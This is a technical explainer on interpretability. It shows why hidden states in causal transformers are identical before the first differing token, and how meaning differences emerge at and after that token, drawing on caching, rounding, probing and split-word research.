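# How Meaning Differences Emerge Across Token Positions in Causal Transformer Language Models

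## Tokens, hidden states and attention

A causal transformer language model is a neural network that uses only the preceding text to assign a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one half that encoded the source sentence and another that generated the output. Causal language models keep only the generating half. Transformers underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

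Changing one word or digit in the input of a causal transformer language model may change its reply completely. This report is about where in the network a small difference in the text becomes a difference in meaning.

### From text to vectors

The model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, which each have a list of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Numbers can also be split, and models differ in how they split them, which matters for a dose written as 8000mg.

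Each token occupies a position, numbered t = 1, 2, and so on up to T, the last. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, in a table that it learned in training. In the original transformer these vectors had 512 numbers each. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, write the starting state at a position as the sum of a word embedding, which depends only on the token, and a position embedding, which depends only on where the token stands:

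h(0,t) = word embedding of the token at t + position embedding of t

The word "bank" therefore starts from the same word embedding whether the text is about rivers or loans. Many newer models drop the position term and add position information in the attention step instead, which does not affect the argument below.

### Layers as a running sum

A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used has 48 layers, and GPT-J has 28. The vector that the model holds for position t after layer l is the hidden state h(l,t). Every layer makes two additions to it, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

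h(l,t) = h(l−1,t) + a(l,t) + m(l,t)

where a(l,t) is the attention output and m(l,t) the feed-forward output. Unrolled to the bottom of the stack, the formula makes each hidden state equal to the starting embedding plus every attention and feed-forward output at that position so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A vector that an early layer adds can survive to the top, although a later layer may also add something that cancels it. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that acts on each position by itself.)

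The feed-forward network takes the vector at one position, widens it with a matrix multiplication (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and narrows the result back to the old width. Vaswani and colleagues apply it "to each position separately and identically", meaning that it uses the same weights at every position and its only input is the vector at that position.

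Although a feed-forward network acts on one position at a time, it can use context from earlier positions, because by the middle layers attention may already have added much of that context to the position's vector. Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, largely to feed-forward networks in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. When a name spans several tokens, it is complete only at the last one, so the network there depends on what attention has collected from the earlier tokens.

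### Attention and the causal mask

Attention lets one position draw on others. It runs in parallel copies called heads, eight per layer in the original transformer. Within a head, three learned matrices turn each hidden state from the layer below into three shorter vectors: a query q(t), a key k(t) and a value vector v(t). The head compares the query at position t with the key at position j by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It then divides by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores in a workable range:

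s(t,j) = q(t) · k(j) / √d_k

The softmax function converts the scores into weights α(t,j) by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the weights are positive or zero and sum to one. The head's output at t is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ_j α(t,j) v(j). Another matrix maps this output back to full width, and the outputs of all the heads together make up a(l,t). The queries and keys therefore determine how much a position draws from each position, while the value vectors determine what it receives.

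Causal models add a causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Yang and colleagues express the mask by setting the score to minus infinity whenever j comes after t. The weight is then zero, since e to the power of minus infinity counts as zero. Suppose that in a text of four tokens the query at position 3 scores 2, 1 and 0 against positions 1, 2 and 3. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and position 4 has a weight of exactly zero, whatever its key. Vaswani and colleagues added the mask to prevent "leftward information flow". During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy each answer from the position to the right.

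The model predicts the next token from h(L,T), the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, where L is the number of layers. It multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Anything in the prompt that influences the first token of the reply has to reach the hidden state at the last prompt position, even though the token there is often just a punctuation mark.

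### The grid of hidden states

The hidden states form a grid with one column per token position, in reading order from left to right, and one row per layer, from the embeddings at the bottom to the last layer at the top. Meng and colleagues treat such a grid as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. One arrow enters h(l,t) from directly below and carries the running sum. Attention adds arrows from the row below, starting in the same column and in every column to its left. No arrow comes from the right, runs sideways within a row or points down.

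Attention arrows are therefore the only ones that cross from one column to another, and they cross in one direction. Geva and colleagues describe the attention sublayers as "the only module that communicates information between positions", and conclude that any critical information from elsewhere in the text must pass through them. This follows from the formulas, without any experiment, because the running sum and the feed-forward network take their inputs from a single column. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) bases a formal proposition on the same distinction between attention heads and feed-forward networks.

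A single attention step can link neighbouring tokens or tokens thousands of positions apart, but depth limits what information it can transfer. Attention in layer l+1 uses the hidden states from layer l, so a later position can receive from an earlier position only the information already present there at layer l. The last layer's output at an earlier position therefore cannot affect any other position in the same pass.

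Now take two inputs, A and B, with the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and lay one grid over the other. The contrast at each cell is the difference between the two hidden states:

Δ(l,t) = h_B(l,t) − h_A(l,t)

Δ(l,t) is a vector whose length measures how far apart the two states are and whose direction shows how they differ. The subtraction makes sense only where the token positions in the two inputs line up, so researchers prefer minimal pairs, which are inputs that are identical except for one small change, usually a single token.

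### The Tylenol pair

One such pair comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers of the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The user says "I feel really great right now", then "I just took {X}000mg of Tylenol", adds that "all my pain is gone!", and asks "Can you help me get some more?" The two prompts differ only in X, which is either 1 or 8. Tylenol is a brand of the painkiller paracetamol, and Sofroniew and colleagues class 1000mg as a safe dose and 8000mg as a life-threatening one. A label for the human speaker comes before the message, and the prompt ends with "Assistant:", after which the model's reply begins.

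| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Same in both inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | The speaker label and the message up to "I just took" | Yes |
| Differing token, at position d | "1" or "8" | No |
| Shared suffix | "000mg of Tylenol" and everything after it | Yes |
| Last prompt token, at position T (also the end of the suffix) | The colon after "Assistant" | Yes |

The choice of d follows Sofroniew and colleagues, who identify the digit as the point where the inputs diverge. If a tokenizer kept "1000" and "8000" whole, the differing token would be the entire number, so its position would already include the zeros.

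The suffix tokens match, but their hidden states can differ because every suffix position can attend to the digit. To reply sensibly to the larger dose, the model has to treat that dose as dangerous and the other as ordinary, not just tell an 8 from a 1. It might represent the danger at the digit, or work it out at later positions that attend to the digit. The digit comes before "mg" and "Tylenol", so the causal mask prevents its hidden state from depending on those later tokens.

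### Present, readable and used

Researchers study this grid with a few standard methods. A probe is a simple classifier, or a projection onto a direction, that reads a property from hidden states. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run to see whether the output changes. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) does this at a single layer and token. Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another in chosen layers. Geva and colleagues used it to trace how factual information moves through GPT-2 and GPT-J.

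These methods support different claims, and conflating them causes much confusion. A difference is *present* at layer l and position t if the two hidden states differ there (Δ(l,t) ≠ 0). A distinction is *readable* there if a probe can recover it from the hidden state. It is *used* if changing it changes the output.

Presence is the weakest of these. The difference is trivially present at the digit, since "1" and "8" have different embeddings before any layer has run. Readability always concerns a particular distinction. In the Tylenol pair, a classifier that tells 8 from 1 will separate the two prompts perfectly, even if the hidden state contains no information about danger. Showing that danger is readable requires a probe that tracks danger across other texts in which the digits vary independently of it. Sofroniew and colleagues take a similar approach. They derived a direction for "terrified"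 from stories about frightened characters, and it separates the two doses in the later layers.

Information must be present in a hidden state for a probe to read it or for the model to use it, because swapping in an identical state changes neither the probe's answer nor the model's output. But information that a probe can read is not necessarily used by the model. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this to human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

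In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small models, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. A probe could read the nesting depth from the hidden states, with a correlation of about 0.67 between its estimates and the true depth in the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by about one point.

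Even this result does not quite show that the depth information was unused. In further tests on queries and keys, Sharma and colleagues found that the readable directions help form the crucial attention link, even though they are not necessary for the output. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that when researchers remove information and the output stays the same, the model may hold a second copy of that information or reach the same output by another path.

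## Why hidden states are identical before the first differing token

In the Tylenol pair, the contrast Δ(l,t) is exactly zero in every layer at every position before the digit, because the vectors there are the same whether a 1 or an 8 follows. There is therefore no difference to read or use at those positions. The vectors' equality follows from the formulas for a causal transformer and holds for any weights, including the random weights a model has before training.

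### Proof by induction over layers

The proof shows that the two runs agree at layer 0, and that agreement at one layer forces agreement at the next.

The starting state at position t depends only on the token there and on t itself. For t < d, the two inputs have the same token at position t, so h_A(0,t) = h_B(0,t).

Now take any position t < d and suppose that the two runs agree at layer l−1 at positions 1 to t. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, write masked attention as a ratio of two sums. For a single head, before the matrix that maps its output back to full width, the ratio is

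Σ_{j≤t} e^{s(t,j)} v(j) / Σ_{j≤t} e^{s(t,j)}

Both sums stop at t. The query at t, and the keys and value vectors at positions 1 to t, come from fixed matrices and from layer l−1 states that are the same in both runs. Every term is therefore the same, and so is the attention output a(l,t). The feed-forward network and layer normalisation use only the vector at position t, so m(l,t) is the same too. Adding a(l,t) and m(l,t) to h(l−1,t) gives h_A(l,t) = h_B(l,t). This holds for every position t before d, so the hidden states across the shared prefix are identical at layer l. The same argument applies to each later layer.

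The usual causal mask acts on the attention scores before the softmax, so later tokens add nothing to the denominator. If a program instead computed the softmax over all positions and then set the later weights to zero, the digit would still affect the denominator and change the weights at "took".

The proof doesn't refer to tokens after position t, so the two inputs may have different lengths and unrelated endings. Furuya and colleagues call any map with this property prefix-causal. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time.

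### A four-token example

Suppose that each hidden state is a single number, that there are no feed-forward networks, and that each position attends equally to itself and to every earlier position. Each layer then adds to each number the average of that number and all earlier ones. Input A has the tokens "just", "took", "1" and "000", with embeddings 2, 4, 6 and 8. Input B replaces "1" with "8", whose embedding is 15, so the inputs first differ at position d = 3. Each cell below gives the value for A and then for B.

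| | Position 1, "just" | Position 2, "took" | Position 3, "1" or "8" | Position 4, "000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 15 | 8, 8 |
| Layer 1 | 4, 4 | 7, 7 | 10, 22 | 13, 15.25 |
| Layer 2 | 8, 8 | 12.5, 12.5 | 17, 33 | 21.5, 27.31 |

In layer 1, position 2 goes from 4 to 4 + (2 + 4)/2 = 7 in both inputs. Position 3 goes to 6 + (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 10 in A and to 15 + (2 + 4 + 15)/3 = 22 in B. Position 4 has the same token in both inputs, so it has the same value at layer 0, but it differs from layer 1 on because its average includes position 3. Positions 1 and 2 would remain identical in the two inputs no matter how many layers were added. Without the mask, position 1 would average all four numbers and reach 7 in A and 9.25 in B after one layer.

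### Linear attention

Some recent models, such as Qwen3.5-4B, replace part of their attention layers with linear attention, which keeps one running summary of the text instead of separate keys and value vectors for every token. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, write the update as

S_t = A_t(S_{t−1}) + B_t, with S_0 = 0

where A_t fades or erases part of the old summary and B_t adds the contribution of the new token. Both depend only on the vector that enters the layer at position t. The summary at t is therefore a function of the layer's inputs at positions 1 to t, which is all that the induction step needs. Hybrid models, which mix both types of layer, have identical prefix states for the same reason.

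### Prefix caching

Companies that run language models use this identity to save computation, a technique called prefix caching. When a thousand users' prompts begin with the same long instructions, the key and value vectors for those instructions are the same in every run, so the server can compute them once, store them and reuse them. Later positions need nothing else from the prefix, because attention uses only the key and value vectors of earlier positions.

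vLLM, an open-source program for running models, divides a prompt into blocks of tokens. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that each block gets an identifier, which the program computes from the tokens in the block and the identifier of the block before it. Two blocks match only if their tokens agree and everything before them agrees too. The phrase "laughed in the distance" after a different opening would have different hidden states, so its stored vectors would be wrong for the new text. vLLM stores only full blocks. In one of its examples, with four tokens to a block, a prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier prompt and vLLM reuses 8 of them. The other two have identical states as well, but their block also contains tokens that differ, so vLLM computes them again.

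SGLang, another such program, keeps its stored vectors in a radix tree, a branching structure that stores the shared opening of different prompts only once. For each new prompt, the program looks up the stored prefix in this tree and reuses its key and value vectors (*SGLang*, 2023).

Commercial services offer the same saving. OpenAI charges up to 95% less for reused tokens and, for GPT-5.6 and later models, stores only prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* requires "100% identical prompt segments" and says the response is the same as it would be without the cache. Both companies advise customers to put material that stays the same first. If the opening line contained a timestamp that changed with each request, the server would have to recompute everything from the timestamp onward.

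Hybrid models are harder to cache, even though the identity holds for them. *HiState* (2026) points out that a running summary at token 5,000 cannot be cut back to what it was at token 3,000, so the server has to save copies along the way. Liu and colleagues report that one copy takes about 49 MiB in Qwen3.5-4B, while the key and value vectors for one token take about 32 KiB. vLLM therefore saves copies only at intervals, which are 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B according to *FrontierReplay* (2026). Liu and colleagues propose rebuilding an approximate summary from recent tokens alone, and in their tests the models kept between 91.4 and 100% of their average quality. A run that starts from a rebuilt summary can differ slightly from a full run of the same text, even before position d.

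### What breaks the identity in practice

The proof applies to tokens, and two texts that start with the same characters may not start with the same tokens. If a tokenizer has "sunset" as a single token, then "the sun" and "the sunset" share their first seven characters but differ from the second token on. Similarly, "took 100mg" and "took 1000mg" both start with "took 100", but a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the right splits 1000 into "1" and "000", so the texts differ from the first digit token on. The safe way to find d is to compare the two lists of token IDs.

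Software can also insert text that the user never sees. Anthropic lists settings that alter the prompt, such as web search, which changes the system prompt when turned on. Two requests with the same visible message may therefore differ before the first word of that message.

Programs that process several inputs together often add filler tokens, called padding, to make the lengths equal. Padding at the end does not affect the real tokens, because the causal mask hides it from them. Padding at the start shifts the real tokens to the right, so if the code counts positions from the first padding token, "took" may be at position 12 in one input and 15 in the other, with different position embeddings. Models that use only the distance between tokens avoid this problem, because the shift doesn't change those distances, but the code still has to block attention to the padding.

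A position code that depends on the total length also makes hidden states differ before the first differing token when two texts have different lengths. Furuya and colleagues use the code t/n in their construction, where t is the token's position and n is the number of tokens. The tenth token then gets 0.25 in a text of 40 tokens and 0.2 in a text of 50, so its states differ from layer 0. Texts of equal length avoid both problems because they need no filler and have the same n.

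Prefix language models apply the causal mask only to the reply and let prompt tokens attend in both directions. Information about the digit therefore reaches the first token of the prompt in layer 1, as in the four-token example without the mask.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Under token-choice routing, the router picks the experts with the highest scores for that token. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) notes that this choice uses only the token's own representation, so the induction step still holds.

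In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the K tokens with the highest scores for it. Suppose K is 2 and an expert's scores are 0.5 for "just", 0.6 for "took", 0.4 for "1" and 0.9 for "8". If the text contains "1", the expert selects "just" and "took". If it contains "8" instead, the expert selects "took" and "8", so the hidden state at "just" loses that expert's contribution because of a token two positions later.

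*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum of the leak at more than 50 bits per token for a model with nine such layers and an average of two in 16 experts active per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. The paper reports that a model with two billion parameters appeared to use the leak in training. When the experts chose tokens from within chunks of 512, the training loss fell abnormally. Shuffling the tokens, which took later tokens out of their original context, removed the drop.

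Some ways around the problem introduce a new dependence. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes one option, in which experts choose among the current tokens of different texts. This keeps each text causal, but makes a token's result depend on which other texts are in the batch. The paper's own method compares each token's score with a stored cutoff, which requires no other tokens. *Lory* (2024) makes one routing decision per layer using the average hidden state of the whole prompt. If the resulting network also processes the prompt itself, the digit affects every prompt position.

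Token-choice routing can also make hidden states differ before the first differing token if each expert processes only a limited number of tokens. When the highest-scoring tokens get the places, a later token can displace an earlier one. Assigning places in reading order prevents this within a text, although tokens from other texts in the batch may still displace the earlier token.

**Rounding.** Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The routines that multiply matrices on graphics processors often add in a different order for different batch sizes. These orders are equivalent over the real numbers but not in floating-point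 arithmetic (*CoRun*, 2026). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that with cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library, the result for the same row of numbers differed from its single-request result at 11 of 12 batch sizes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and model of processors can also affect the result.

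These small errors can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 distinct replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server, and its answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

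Prefix caching can itself alter the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab describes attention code that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored and new tokens separately. It splits 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones into five blocks, but 128 new tokens into four, so the sums are grouped differently. vLLM's claim that caching "won't change model outputs" is therefore mathematically true, but whether every bit stays the same depends on the software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines for both training and inference. vLLM and SGLang also have deterministic modes, which Xin and colleagues found take 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per output token. That slowdown is a serious drawback for a busy service but acceptable for an experiment on a few hundred pairs.

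Rounding errors can also distort a probe's results. If all the dangerous prompts in a dataset are longer than the safe ones, the software may add numbers in a different order for each group, and the rounding errors will then correlate with the labels.

### Checking the identity with a tolerance

A simple check is to compute the largest relative contrast over all layers and all positions before d:

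ε = max ‖Δ(l,t)‖ / ‖h_A(l,t)‖

The cleanest test is to run two inputs of equal length one at a time on the same machine, with prefix caching and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) turned off. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got the same bits each time, and argues that the whole forward pass is equally repeatable. Under these conditions, ε should be exactly zero in an ordinary causal transformer. A mixture-of-experts model may still show some noise, because the digit can change how many tokens each expert receives and so the order of additions.

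If the inputs have different lengths or must run in different batches, the researcher should set the tolerance by running input A under both conditions and measuring how far its states move. A prefix contrast of about that size is probably rounding error. The number format gives a rough idea of how much to expect. A single rounding step causes a relative error of up to about 0.4% in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for large models, and up to about 0.000006% in 32-bit arithmetic. An ε of 0.01 after dozens of layers may be harmless in bfloat16, but in 32-bit arithmetic it would point to a fault.

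A fixed absolute tolerance is less reliable because hidden states differ in scale between models and layers. Nikolaou and colleagues decided that two last-token states would count as identical if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and the distances between different prompts in their tests were far larger. But in a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, rounding alone changed a result by up to 1,669 when each output was the sum of 4,096 products and the entries were as large as 1,000.

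Thinking Machines Lab warns against loosening the tolerance until a failing test passes. Repeating the run in 32-bit arithmetic is more informative, because rounding errors shrink by several orders of magnitude while a leak from a later token stays about the same size. Where the contrast first appears helps locate the fault. A contrast at layer 0 suggests a problem with the tokens or their positions. If the contrast begins in an attention step, the likely cause is the mask, and if it begins in a feed-forward step, the likely cause is the routing.

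### Expectations about the next token

The prefix states cannot depend on the digit, but they can encode a prediction of it. At "took", the model predicts the next token from the words so far. A despairing opening might make a dangerous dose more probable than a cheerful opening would. Both prompts in the Tylenol pair have the same opening, so the prediction is the same.

Once the prefix is fixed, the hidden state at t < d is a constant, and a constant carries no information about which token came next:

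I(token at d ; h(l,t) | prefix) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The condition on the prefix matters because, across texts with many different openings, a probe on the states before the dose may predict fairly well whether the dose will be dangerous. Such a probe has picked up a forecast based on the opening, which is evidence about the model's expectations but not evidence that the model has recognised danger in a dose it hasn't yet processed.

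### The prefix as a negative control

The two inputs in a matched pair share a prefix but have opposite labels, so a probe cannot predict the label from the prefix better than chance. This makes the prefix positions a good negative control, since any apparent effect there would indicate a mistake. At any position t < d, before the first differing token, the probe gives the same answer for both inputs and is right about exactly one of them. Apart from rounding, its accuracy on any set of complete pairs is therefore 50%, however small the set.

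If a probe does better, either the data or the code has a flaw, or the model or software has one of the properties that break the identity. The pairs may not match, for instance because someone wrote the dangerous prompts with a slightly different opening. The code may read the wrong position, such as d instead of d−1, or average over the whole text before applying the probe.

Accuracy below 50% is also a warning sign. It can occur when one input of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because a probe that has memorised the first gives the second the same label, which is wrong. Both inputs of a pair should therefore go into the same set.

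One control for activation patching is to patch a prefix state from run B into run A. The output should stay the same, apart from rounding. If it changes by more than that, the patching code has an error or the two prefixes are not identical.

Passing the control does not show that a probe reads danger, since one that only tells an 8 from a 1 passes too.

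## What the differing token can and cannot represent

The digit is the easiest position in the Tylenol pair to analyse. The tokens to its left are identical in the two runs, and the causal mask hides the tokens to its right, so Δ(l,d) depends only on the two digits, "1" and "8", and the shared words before them.

### From the embedding upward

At layer 0 the position embedding is the same in both inputs and cancels, which leaves

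Δ(0,d) = word embedding of "8" − word embedding of "1"

This vector is the same whether the text is about pills or football scores. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares word meanings across layers, leaves out layer 0 because the embeddings there mostly reflect the word itself, not its context.

Context arrives in the first attention layer. The prefix has the same keys and value vectors in both runs, but the digit's own query, key and value vector all differ. For a single head, the difference between the two outputs at d is

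Σ_{j<d} [α_B(d,j) − α_A(d,j)] v(j) + α_B(d,d) v_B(d) − α_A(d,d) v_A(d)

The sum covers the prefix tokens, which the two digits weight differently. The last two terms come from the digit attending to itself. Suppose the prefix is only "just took". The query of "1" scores 1, 0 and 0 against "just", "took" and itself, and the query of "8" scores 0, 1 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212 for "1", and 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212 for "8". Run B therefore receives 0.364 more of the value vector at "took" and 0.364 less of the one at "just". Each of these vectors is the same in both runs, but it contributes to the contrast because the two digits weight it differently.

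Without those unequal weights, the prefix could have no effect on the contrast. In the earlier four-token example, where every position attended equally to itself and to all earlier positions, the contrast at position 3 was 9, 12 and 16 in layers 0, 1 and 2. Changing the embeddings for "just" and "took" would not have changed these numbers, because the prefix added the same amounts to both runs.

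In a real transformer, the prefix also affects the contrast through the feed-forward network. For example, attention to the prefix might add −10 to an entry that is 6 in run A and 15 in run B, giving −4 and 5. The feed-forward network then sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves 0 and 5, so the difference shrinks from 9 to 5. If attention had added 10 instead, the difference would have stayed at 9.

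Every later layer repeats these steps on inputs that can already contain information from earlier positions. The key and value vectors at "took", for example, can carry information about the whole opening. In this way a model can turn the identity of a word into a meaning that depends on the prefix. "Hard" starts from the same embedding in "the mattress was hard" and "the exam was hard", but can end up with quite different states.

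The layer where this happens depends on the model and the measure. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which matches brain recordings to a model's hidden states, uses layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32, on the grounds that the final layer probably reflects expectations about the next token more than a middle layer does.

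*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that training optimises the final-layer state to predict the next token, so two texts with similar likely continuations can have similar final states even if their meanings differ. If a model predicts much the same tokens after "took 1" as after "took 8", the contrast at the digit may shrink towards the final layer. A small contrast there therefore doesn't rule out a large one in the middle layers.

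### Why the digit cannot establish the overdose

The argument for the prefix also sets a limit at d. Once tokens 1 to d are fixed, the hidden states at the digit carry no information about what follows:

I(tokens after d ; h(l,d) | tokens 1 to d) = 0

"I just took 8000mg of Tylenol", "I just took 8mg of melatonin", "I just took 8 weeks off work" and "I just took 8 exams in ten days" all begin with "I just took 8". If the tokenizer keeps the "8" as a separate token, its hidden states are the same in all four texts, in every layer. Only the first text describes a life-threatening dose, but the zeros, the unit and the name of the drug all come after the "8", so no hidden state at that token can establish that there has been an overdose.

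At the digit, the model can at most represent a prediction that the text will describe a dangerous dose. Suppose 3% of texts with this opening and an 8 go on to describe one, compared with 1% of those with a 1. A well-trained model might represent that difference at the digit, and a danger probe might then give the "8" a slightly higher score. But the probe would give the "8" the same score if the phrase turned out to be "8 weeks off work".

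The limit comes from English word order, which usually puts the amount before the unit and the substance. Sofroniew and colleagues also used a simpler template, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where the unit and drug again follow the number. They measured emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant", which can attend to the number, the unit and the drug.

In a sentence such as "My Tylenol dose today, in grams, was 8", the drug and unit come before the digit instead of after it, so the model could recognise the danger at the digit itself. A "1" in the same place would not show that the dose was safe, because the next token might be a "0".

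### Words that carry their own meaning

Other differing tokens carry much more of the meaning themselves. In "This week has been hard" and "This week has been good", one word is already unfavorable and the other favorable. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) argues that language models rely on a kind of lexical store, which holds semantic information for each word in the vocabulary. If so, part of the contrast between a bad week and a good one may be readable at layer 0, before the model has used any context. By contrast, the embeddings of "1" and "8" can supply a difference in quantity, but not whether the quantity is harmful.

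Later text can still reverse the meaning that the differing token suggests. "This week has been hard to beat" describes a good week, and "This week has been good for nothing" describes a bad one. The state at "hard" is exactly the same as in a sentence about a bad week that begins with the same words. "Hard" supports a much stronger guess about the sentence's meaning than "8" does, but the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting the state at either one.

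### Words of several tokens

When a tokenizer splits a word, the first differing token may be only a fragment of it. For example, if "poor" is split into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or", the inputs differ at the first piece, and "or" belongs to the shared suffix. The contrast at "or" is therefore zero at layer 0, but each word becomes complete at that position once attention has brought in information from the first piece.

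Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in Llama2-7B. They artificially split English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so they could compare each split word with its intact form. They measured success by the cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) between the state at the last piece and the state of the intact word, near the top of the network. The split "po" + "or" scored 0.91, while "err" + "or" scored 0.48. Among the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the most probable next token matched that of the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

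They then assembled 6,409 pairs with the same last piece and different first pieces, each with one successful split and one failed one. Using activation patching, they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run, and checked whether the word from the successful run emerged. Before patching, the failed run had a similarity of about 0.43 to that word, against 0.95 in the successful run. Patching the attention output of Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. (Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their Layer 1 is the second layer.)

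Early attention also moves information between neighbouring words, so part of this effect might be unrelated to assembling a word. Busigin and Pinter tested this with sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a measure that suited both these sequences and split words. The same intervention closed 6.2% of the gap for the sequences and 50.8% for split words.

The result was quite different when the pairs shared the first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", so that the differing token was the last piece. Patching the Layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because attention fetched nearly the same signal from "fo" in both runs. Patching that layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a weak signal about the earlier piece, and that the feed-forward network combines it with the piece at the later position.

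Words split into more pieces need more layers. Patching the whole hidden state at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at all of the middle pieces with states from the failed run, the score at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

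All twelve models tested showed the same two stages. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate embedding for each position needed five to ten.

The method requires an intact version of each word, so it leaves out names and rare words that tokenizers always split. Busigin and Pinter regard these words as an open question. They also do not test whether the model assembles "8" and "000" into a number in the same way, though the causal mask prevents it from doing so before "000".

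Researchers who need one vector per word must choose which token positions to use. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* uses the state at the last piece, such as "crew" in "corkscrew", which Llama-3.1 splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". *From Associations to Activations* averages the states at all the pieces. For "folder" and "food", this average includes the state at "fo", where the contrast is exactly zero, so the averaged contrast is half the contrast at the last piece.

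### Meaning that depends on later text

A whole word can also be ambiguous until later text makes its meaning clear. "The seal was hungry" and "The seal was broken" have identical hidden states at "seal", so the model cannot represent the animal there in one sentence and the stopper in the other. The difference in meaning can only appear from the first differing token, "hungry" or "broken", onward.

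In *RSD*, Jin (2026) looked for this effect in GPT-2 using Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, labeled by whether the word has the same sense in both. Jin approximated each hidden state as a mixture of three reference points and measured how close the two sentences' mixtures were, first at the shared word and then at the final token. The scores below give the probability that a random same-sense pair is closer than a random different-sense pair, so 0.5 is chance.

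| Word | Same-sense pairs | Different-sense pairs | Best score at the word | Best score at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make | 25 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| break | 16 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
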